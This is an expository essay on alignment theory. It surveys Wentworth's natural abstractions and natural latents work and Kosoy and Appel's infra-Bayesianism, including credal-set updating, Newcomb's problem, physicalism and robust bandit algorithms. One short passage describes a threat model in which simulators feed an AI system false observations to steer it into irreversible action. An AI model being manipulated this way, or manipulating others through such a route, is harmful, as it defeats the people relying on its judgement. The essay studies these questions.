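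This approach also explains Wentworth's disagreement with MIRI. He thought MIRI had mostly asked how to design an AI system with certain guarantees, when it should have asked how agents work in general, including bacteria and markets. He argued that nobody trying to understand how *E. coli* makes decisions would begin with agents that search for proofs. He still considered MIRI the best organisation doing this sort of work. The same examples came up in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an interview about the research plan.

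By *The Plan* (2023), the second step had become less ambitious. Wentworth hoped to search an existing AI system's concepts for a good target and redirect the system towards it, rather than build a system that learns human values from scratch.

### Is "justice" as natural as "tree"?

The project post was popular on LessWrong, where moderators curated it. Shah thought weak versions of the hypothesis were obviously true. For example, anyone could predict that GPT-3 would answer a new kind of question in real words rather than random characters. He called Wentworth's version much stronger and was excited to see how it turned out.

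John Maxwell, a commenter, distinguished a "useful" version of the hypothesis, in which short summaries are good enough for many predictions, from a "unique" version, in which there is only one natural set of summaries, so an AI system's will match ours. Maxwell believed only the useful version. Different cultures and academic fields use different abstractions even though their members have nearly identical brains, and some ancient cultures had no concept of zero. Similarly, a more advanced mind might have concepts that we lack. Maxwell was still optimistic, because a system that learned enough useful abstractions would probably learn ours too, and the remaining task would be to find ours among them.

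Another commenter doubted that all human concepts are equally natural. The concept of a tree depends mostly on trees, but the concept of justice probably also depends on human social instincts, which are complicated products of a particular evolutionary history. An AI system could study every court case in the world and still learn a slightly different concept of justice.

Wentworth replied that natural abstractions are discrete. A mind may or may not have the concept of a tree, depending on what it has seen and what it cares about, but no other natural concept is almost the same. He pointed out that people learn a new word from a few examples, which would be impossible if they had to choose among every conceivable grouping of atoms. When a reader objected that concepts should shift gradually as a mind's values or senses change, he compared concepts to clusters of points on a graph. Two methods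 of finding clusters may disagree slightly about the edges, but one will find six clusters and another three, with nothing in between.

The comparison works well for trees, which do form a cluster. It is less convincing for justice, because nobody has shown that just acts form a cluster independently of the people judging them. Word learning doesn't settle this either, since the teacher and the learner are both human. A further comment identified a case where values seem certain to matter, which is when even the best summary is too long for a mind to hold. The mind then has to leave something out, and what it can omit depends on what it wants.

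Leon Lang objected instead that the idea was close to a tautology. That is a reasonable criticism of the Telephone Theorem, whose short proof mostly spells out what it means for information to survive. It applies less well to the claims of human-compatibility and convergence, which could easily be false.

Lang then wrote the most thorough outside assessment, *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* (2023), with Lawrence Chan and Erik Jenner. The paper separated the claim that many minds learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical description of those abstractions, which could be wrong even if the minds do converge. It also criticised the agenda's progress, relevance to alignment and research methods. Two years into the project, Chan and Lang were supplying formal proofs of its central results, Chan for the Telephone Theorem and Lang for the extended Koopman–Pitman–Darmois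 theorem.

### Natural latents

Wentworth's later work with David Lorell replaced "far away" with a condition that doesn't involve distance or limits. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them with different hidden, or latent, variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that, whatever variable Bob uses, hers is a function of his, meaning that anyone who knows the value of his can work out the value of hers.

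The answer is that hers must be a natural latent, which meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** The parts of the system are conditionally independent given the latent.
- **Redundancy.** Each part is enough to determine the latent by itself.

Temperature is a natural latent for two distant portions of a gas in equilibrium. Given the temperature, the molecules in one portion provide no further information about those in the other, and a thermometer gives the same reading in either portion.

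In Ana's earlier example, rain meets the mediation condition for the wet street and the neighbour's umbrella. But it fails redundancy, because neither sight alone makes her more than 90% sure that it rained. Suppose Bob has no concept of rain and explains everything by whether the street is wet. His variable trivially meets the mediation condition too, since once he knows the state of the street he can learn nothing more about it from the umbrella, but nobody could recover Ana's concept of rain from his variable.

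Now suppose they observe 20 neighbours on each of two streets, and each neighbour decides independently whether to carry an umbrella. Either street alone is now enough to tell almost perfectly whether it rained, with less than a thousandth of a bit of uncertainty left. This makes rain an approximate natural latent. Any explanation Bob gives for the umbrellas must therefore contain the information about whether it rained, as long as it accounts for the connection between the streets.

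The proof uses the same reasoning. Bob's variable must contain everything the two streets have in common, because the streets are independent given that variable. Each street determines the answer to "did it rain?", so the answer is something they have in common, and Bob's variable determines it too. Conversely, Bob could use either street as his variable, so Alice can be sure that his variable determines hers only if each street does, which is the redundancy condition. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents for the same observations, each variable determines the other. These results hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

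This is a much better argument for convergence than Wentworth had in 2021, but its assumptions are demanding. Alice and Bob must already make the same predictions and agree on how to divide the world into parts. Many systems have no natural latent, even approximately. When Bob's variable does determine Alice's, this means only that a translation exists, and finding it in an AI system with billions of internal numbers could be very hard.

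### The $500 conjecture

A looser definition of a natural latent, which Wentworth and Lorell call stochastic, requires only that once someone has seen one part, the other adds no information about the latent. Neither part has to determine the latent, as the strict, or deterministic, definition requires. For example, suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, and then another thousand. The bias roughly meets the stochastic condition, because the second batch improves her estimate only a little. It does not meet the deterministic condition, because neither batch is enough to determine the bias to many decimal places.

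Stochastic natural latents are easier to find in data, but the guarantee about translation applies to deterministic ones. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one that is not much worse. *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* announced a second prize for a related question whose solution could also settle the first.

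That August they announced that they had solved the problem themselves, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where "∃" means "there exists". Their proof gave the deterministic latent an error at most about nine times that of the stochastic one. It depended on an earlier result, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, to which Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a counterexample in October.

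Wentworth and Lorell's mistake was to shrink the probabilities in the problem until the differences between them were tiny, then use an approximation that is valid for nearly equal probabilities. Shrinking 0.02 and 0.01 to 0.0002 and 0.0001 makes the difference tiny, but one is still twice the other. Their own numerical tests had turned up similar counterexamples, which they had dismissed as rounding errors. After checking, they thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory. The theorem about Alice and Bob was unaffected because it uses the deterministic definition from the start.

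In August 2026 Lorell published a new proof after about a month of work with AI models. He called it "not suitable for even impolite human company", but it is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A reader who had separately stated the conjecture in Lean confirmed that the proof covered that version too.

The theorem now holds with a factor of 1,771 instead of nine. If a stochastic natural latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, the theorem guarantees a deterministic one with an error of at most 1.771 bits. That bound is useless for a yes-or-no question, which contains only one bit. Readers, also using AI models, soon reduced the factor to 96, which lowers the bound to 0.096 bits. They also proved that the factor can't be below 1.948, which is close to the true value suggested by numerical tests, and extended the theorem to more than two parts.

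Lorell still wants a proof that people can understand, and one that shows how to construct the deterministic latent, not just that it exists. A neater version of the theorem, in which the deterministic latent must mediate at least as well as the stochastic one, is false. One of the people who worked on the improvements didn't think the problem was especially important to the natural abstractions agenda. That seems right, since the theorem connects two definitions but doesn't show that any real mind's concepts meet either of them.

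### Do separately trained networks agree?

Wentworth and Lorell think convergence is the normal outcome in practice. They point out that researchers find what appear to be human concepts inside neural networks, and can often combine parts of separately trained networks into one that works. They also cite Huh and colleagues, who suggested in 2024 that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations, an idea known as the Platonic representation hypothesis.

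Ziyin and Chuang give a detailed proof of an extreme form of the hypothesis for embedded deep linear networks, a simple kind of network. They consider two such networks that differ in number of layers, layer widths and training data, both trained by stochastic gradient descent. After training, a rotation alone turns the representation in any layer of one network into the representation in any layer of the other.

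This result is direct evidence for convergence, though only in a very simple model, and the proof suggests at least six ways the agreement can break down. The networks also agree for a different reason than the one Wentworth first emphasised. Most of their equally good solutions do not match, but gradient descent happens to pick ones that do. The agreement therefore comes from the training method as well as the structure of the world, and a mind that learned in another way might not share it. This makes the result closer to a selection theorem than to the Telephone Theorem. The result also does not test human-compatibility, because two networks could agree perfectly on concepts that no person has.

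## Infra-Bayesianism: learning when no hypothesis is exactly true

Kosoy asked how well a learner can do when none of its hypotheses describes the world exactly. This question applies whatever variables the learner uses, whereas Garrabrant and Wentworth asked which variables a mind would use.

The question belongs to Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which aims to state alignment as a problem in the mathematics of learning and prove that some algorithm solves it. Such proofs usually limit regret, the amount by which a learner's reward falls short of a benchmark strategy's. For learners that act as well as predict, nearly all the known limits assumed realizability, meaning that one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly true. That assumption fails for an agent smaller than its world. In a March 2021 interview on AXRP, Kosoy told Daniel Filan that the same problem arises between agents,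 because two agents usually can't each include the other among their hypotheses.

Kosoy and Appel, who posts as Diffractor, began publishing infra-Bayesianism, their answer to this problem, in August 2020 with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. *The Many Faces of Infra-Beliefs* followed in April 2021, and infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of agents that are part of the physical world, in November, according to LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page.

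### Hypotheses that leave things open

Suppose every bit in a long sequence is 0, and a Bayesian learner initially gives equal odds to two hypotheses. Under the first, every even-numbered bit is 0 and each odd-numbered bit has a 90% chance of being 1. Under the second, the even bits are fair coin flips and each odd bit has a 90% chance of being 0. The first hypothesis is exactly right about the even bits. But each pair of zeros has probability 0.1 under the first hypothesis and 0.45 under the second, so after ten pairs the learner favours the second by more than three million to one. It now gives the next even bit only a 50% chance of being 0, because the first hypothesis's errors on the odd bits outweighed its accuracy on the even ones.

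This happens because a Bayesian hypothesis must give a probability to everything, including matters the learner knows nothing about. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can instead be a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions. (A convex set contains every mixture of its members.) The hypothesis "every even bit is 0" is the set of all distributions that make this certain. The odd bits can then be anything, even a sequence no computer could calculate. Economists and decision theorists already used credal sets, and Kosoy and Appel brought them into the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards.

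The agent values each action by its lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set, and chooses the action with the highest value. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7. The agent values a bet that pays 1 on heads at 0.4, so it prefers a sure 0.45. A Bayesian whose average estimate is 0.55 would take the bet. The infra-Bayesian agent values the same bet on tails at 0.3, but it values the two bets together at 1, because one of them must pay.

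Some Forum readers thought this too pessimistic, since most of what an agent doesn't understand about its surroundings is not trying to hurt it. One reply is that the agent takes the worst case only within each hypothesis, and averages over hypotheses with ordinary prior probabilities. Suppose it gives a 50% probability to the hypothesis above and 50% to a narrower one, in which the chance of heads is between 0.6 and 0.7. The bet is now worth 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5, and the agent takes it. The worst case is also only a lower bound, and the agent will usually do better in a world without an adversary. Still, this reply works only if the agent has narrow hypotheses, because an agent with only vague ones will keep turning down good bets.

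### Keeping to a plan

Diffractor and Vanessa use a small example to show why applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in a credal set, the obvious way to update it, fails.

The agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments, COPY or REVERSE HEADS, and has no probabilities for which one. In COPY, it gets a reward of 1 if it says what the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 after tails whatever it says, and after heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

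Before the toss, the best plan is to say "tails" every time. On average this earns 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so the agent is guaranteed an average of at least 0.5. Saying what the coin shows would earn 1 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS.

Now the coin lands heads. If the agent forgets about the tails branch, it finds that each answer pays 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

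Kosoy and Appel's rule keeps the value of the branch that didn't happen as an added constant. Tails had a probability of 0.5, and the plan earns 1 on tails in COPY and 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS, so the constant is 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. The heads branch keeps its original weight of 0.5.

| After heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
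| Say "tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

These are the totals the agent calculated before the toss, so it makes the same choice. Counting the outcome that didn't happen also matters in counterfactual mugging, where an agent that ignores it refuses to pay, even though it would have committed to paying before the toss.

An infradistribution is a set whose members each consist of a probability distribution μ, a weight λ and a constant b. A member's value for a reward function f is λ × (the expected value of f under μ) + b, and the infradistribution's value for f is the lowest of its members' values. After an update, the agent shifts and rescales the values so that a guaranteed reward of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed reward of 1 is worth 1, which doesn't change the ranking of actions. A credal set is the special case in which every weight is 1 and every constant is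 0. If the set has only one member, the update rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

The rule was less new than the rest of the theory. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a second interview with Filan, Kosoy acknowledged that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already published an equivalent rule, written as rankings of possible plans.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Causal decision theory, which considers only an action's effects, recommends taking both boxes because the money is already in place. But agents who take only the closed box leave with $1,000,000, while agents who take both leave with $1,000.

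In Newcomb's problem, an infra-Bayesian agent can't include an exact model of the predictor among its hypotheses, because the predictor contains a model of the agent. So it uses a hypothesis that doesn't specify the prediction. On its own, this hypothesis leads the agent to wrongly take both boxes, because the worst case for taking one box is $0, while the worst case for taking both is $1,000.

Kosoy and Appel fix this by adding an infinite reward, which they call Nirvana, whenever the agent's action contradicts the prediction. The predictor is reliable, so the agent never sees this happen, and the hypothesis fits everything the agent observes.

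| | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | ∞ | 1,000,000 |
| Take both | ∞ | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A wrong prediction can no longer be the worst case, and the agent takes one box.

Kosoy admitted to Filan that she had introduced the infinite reward as an ad hoc device. She and Appel had since found a better reason for it, which she said a forthcoming post would explain, apparently *The Many Faces of Infra-Beliefs*. If a hypothesis treats an event as impossible, the set of distributions that could follow the event is empty. The minimum over an empty set is infinity, so the event gets infinite reward.

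The device doesn't work for every problem with a predictor. Suppose the closed box is made of glass, and the predictor fills it only if it expects the agent to take just that box after seeing it full. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both, it leaves the box empty. The agent then never sees a full box and can't prove the prediction wrong, so the worst case is an empty box, whatever the agent would have done with a full one. Kosoy and Appel's condition for success, pseudocausality, is that nothing may depend on the agent's choices in a situation that has zero probability. If the predictor occasionally filled the box by mistake, the agent could sometimes prove it wrong, and the device would work again.

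Kosoy regards failure in the remaining cases as acceptable, because anyone can invent a problem that penalizes a particular kind of agent. That is reasonable for problems designed against one kind of agent, but the glass-box problem isn't, since it pays any agent that would take only that box after seeing that it is full.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

AIXI and most other formal agents receive observations and send out actions, with a sharp boundary between the agent and everything else. Such an agent can't use the laws of physics to predict its observations until it adds a "bridge rule" that translates particles or fields into those observations, such as the pixels of its camera. Kosoy and Appel argued in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) that this leads to strange beliefs. For example, throwing a towel over the camera turns every pixel black. This event is very simple to describe in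 pixels, so the agent takes seriously the possibility that the laws of physics change whenever it happens.

Kosoy also worried about a more dangerous mistake, which Paul Christiano had described. Beings in another universe might simulate an AI system in ours and write its observations somewhere that is easy to describe in their own physics. The hypothesis that the system is in their simulation would need a much simpler bridge rule, so it could be 100 bits shorter than the true hypothesis. A system that favours simple hypotheses would consider it 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely. The simulators could supply accurate observations for years, followed by a false prediction that leads the system to do something irreversible.

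A physicalist hypothesis describes the universe without taking any particular observer's point of view. It is a joint belief about the state of the physical world and the outputs of computer programs. To find out whether the universe is running a program, the agent compares what the world would look like if the program's output were 0 with what it would look like if the output were 1. If a screen always shows the output, the two worlds look different, and the universe is running the program. If the screen shows 0 either way, the agent has no sign that the program is running. In an intermediate case, the screen always shows 0 when the output is 0, but shows 1 only 30% of the time when the output is 1. The universe then runs the program with a probability of at least 30%. Kosoy and Appel call the general form of this calculation the bridge transform.

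The agent locates itself in the same way, using its own source code. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent imagines that its program, given a red room as input, raises its left hand, and then imagines that it raises its right hand instead. If the physical world differs between the two cases, the universe is running the program on that input, and the hypothesis predicts a red room. This calculation depends on leaving the outputs of programs open. With ordinary Bayesian hypotheses, the calculation would imply that nearly every program is always running.

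But the agent can never be certain that a program is not running, because its model of physics may leave out some finer level of detail at which the program does run. Since the agent plans for the worst case, it would gain nothing from a preference against running a program. The theory therefore includes a monotonicity principle, under which the agent can never prefer that fewer programs run. For example, if an agent cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room, it cannot rank any outcome below seeing neither or above seeing both. The principle also implies that the agent can consider nothing worse than the destruction of the universe.

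A reader objected that people can easily imagine outcomes worse than death. Kosoy replied that she didn't know how the framework could describe people with such preferences. The first possibility she listed was that the framework was wrong or incomplete. She knew of some ways to extend it but found them uglier. In a later review of the post, she called this the strongest objection to the theory and wrote that every solution she knew required "biting a strange philosophical bullet". Physicalism was still her best guess about how an agent should reason about a world it belongs to.

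The monotonicity principle severely limits a theory meant to help with alignment, because preventing suffering is an ordinary human goal and a monotonic agent can't directly have that goal. In *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (2023), David Matolcsi argued that the problem comes from infra-Bayesianism itself, so giving up physicalism would not be enough to avoid it. Marcus Ogren published a version of physicalism without monotonicity in April 2025.

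### Readers who bounced off

Many Forum readers thought the theory mattered but couldn't get through it. One commented on the physicalism post that newcomers immediately hit "a giant wall of math" for which they have no intuition. The sequence's introduction has 111 points on LessWrong and 62 comments, while *The Many Faces of Infra-Beliefs*, with an estimated reading time of 63 minutes, has 30 points and six comments.

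In March 2022 Demski advertised for a mathematician who could explain infra-Bayesianism, in *[Closed] Job Offering*. He found the theory very promising because it gives guarantees about an agent's decisions, whereas MIRI's logical induction gives them only about predictions. But several people had told him they "bounced off" the existing posts, and he suspected that nearly everyone did. He had worked carefully through the first three and still wasn't confident enough to use the ideas in his research. The advertisement has 130 points, more than either the introduction or the physicalism post.

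The comments under it contain some of the clearest short accounts of the theory. Demski described an infradistribution as a generalised set of probability distributions that, unlike a plain set, has a good update rule. Kosoy replied that she wasn't sure the update rule was necessary. She said that good learning algorithms seemed more important in practice, and that she had only begun to work on them.

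Someone got the job, and exercises, videos and several competing introductions followed. In 2023 Wentworth offered $500 for an explanation in the language of game theory. A note on the original sequence now recommends that newcomers start instead with *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, by Brittany Gelb, because the original's notation is obsolete and it was not written for teaching. Gelb begins with the reasons for the theory, then covers ordinary reinforcement learning. Only the last part goes beyond credal sets, and it applies the theory to Newcomb's problem, including the glass-box version, and to counterfactual mugging.

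### From regret bounds to working programs

Kosoy's later work on learning algorithms mostly concerns bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among actions, called arms, and each choice produces an outcome and a reward. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe the infra-Bayesian version, which Kosoy first called "imprecise bandits". Each hypothesis assigns every arm a credal set over outcomes. In each round, the learner picks an arm and an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for it. Regret compares the learner's reward with the highest reward that any arm guarantees under the true hypothesis, whatever the adversary does.

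In 2024 Kosoy proved that, for a large class of these problems, a learner can keep its total regret over T rounds to at most a constant times √T, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows. Appel and Kosoy extended the approach in 2025 to a broader class of decision problems, including a basic form of reinforcement learning. Neither result showed that a computer could run the learner in a reasonable time.

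Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues published the first small implementation in May 2026, in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. They first checked that an infra-Bayesian agent with a single distribution behaves exactly like a Bayesian one. They then gave the agent two arms whose chances of reward could change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always chose the second arm, and would have done so even if the first had kept giving rewards more often. A Bayesian agent did worse if its prior favoured the first arm, but one with a uniform prior would have made the same choice as the infra-Bayesian agent.

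Their version of Newcomb's problem used payoffs of $10 and $1 instead of $1 million and $1,000. The agent took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55, which is the best strategy. But the agent knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn.

The most informative experiment had two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In "risky" worlds, the 0.7 arm also had a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to its world being risky.

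| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, and no better than one with a correct prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to high regret. Each pull of the worse arm loses 0.4 on average in a safe world, so a regret of 39.6 is equivalent to 99 such pulls. This illustrates the readers' complaint about pessimism. The agent's hypothesis allowed for a trap, so it avoided the arm that might have one and did not find out that there was none.

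In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak studied computing time. In their problem, arms and outcomes are points in a ball, rewards are linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the arm to the average outcome. For example, a hypothesis might specify the sum of two quantities but not the value of each.

Kosoy and Pathak's learner keeps a region of outcomes that it considers possible, which starts small. It picks the arm with the best worst case within the region and plays it repeatedly. If the average outcome falls too far outside the region, the learner enlarges the region and chooses again. An early version played each arm for a fixed number of rounds, and its regret over T rounds grew as T^(2/3), or about 10,000 for a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. The final version moves on as soon as the average is surprising enough, which reduces regret to about √T,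 and no learner can do substantially better. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Kosoy and Pathak proved the weaker result mostly by themselves, and the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T.

They also proved that small changes make the problem NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for solving it could be used to quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Two such changes are letting the outcomes range over a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle) instead of a ball, and giving the set of arms flat faces. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. In another example, finding the best arm is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard.
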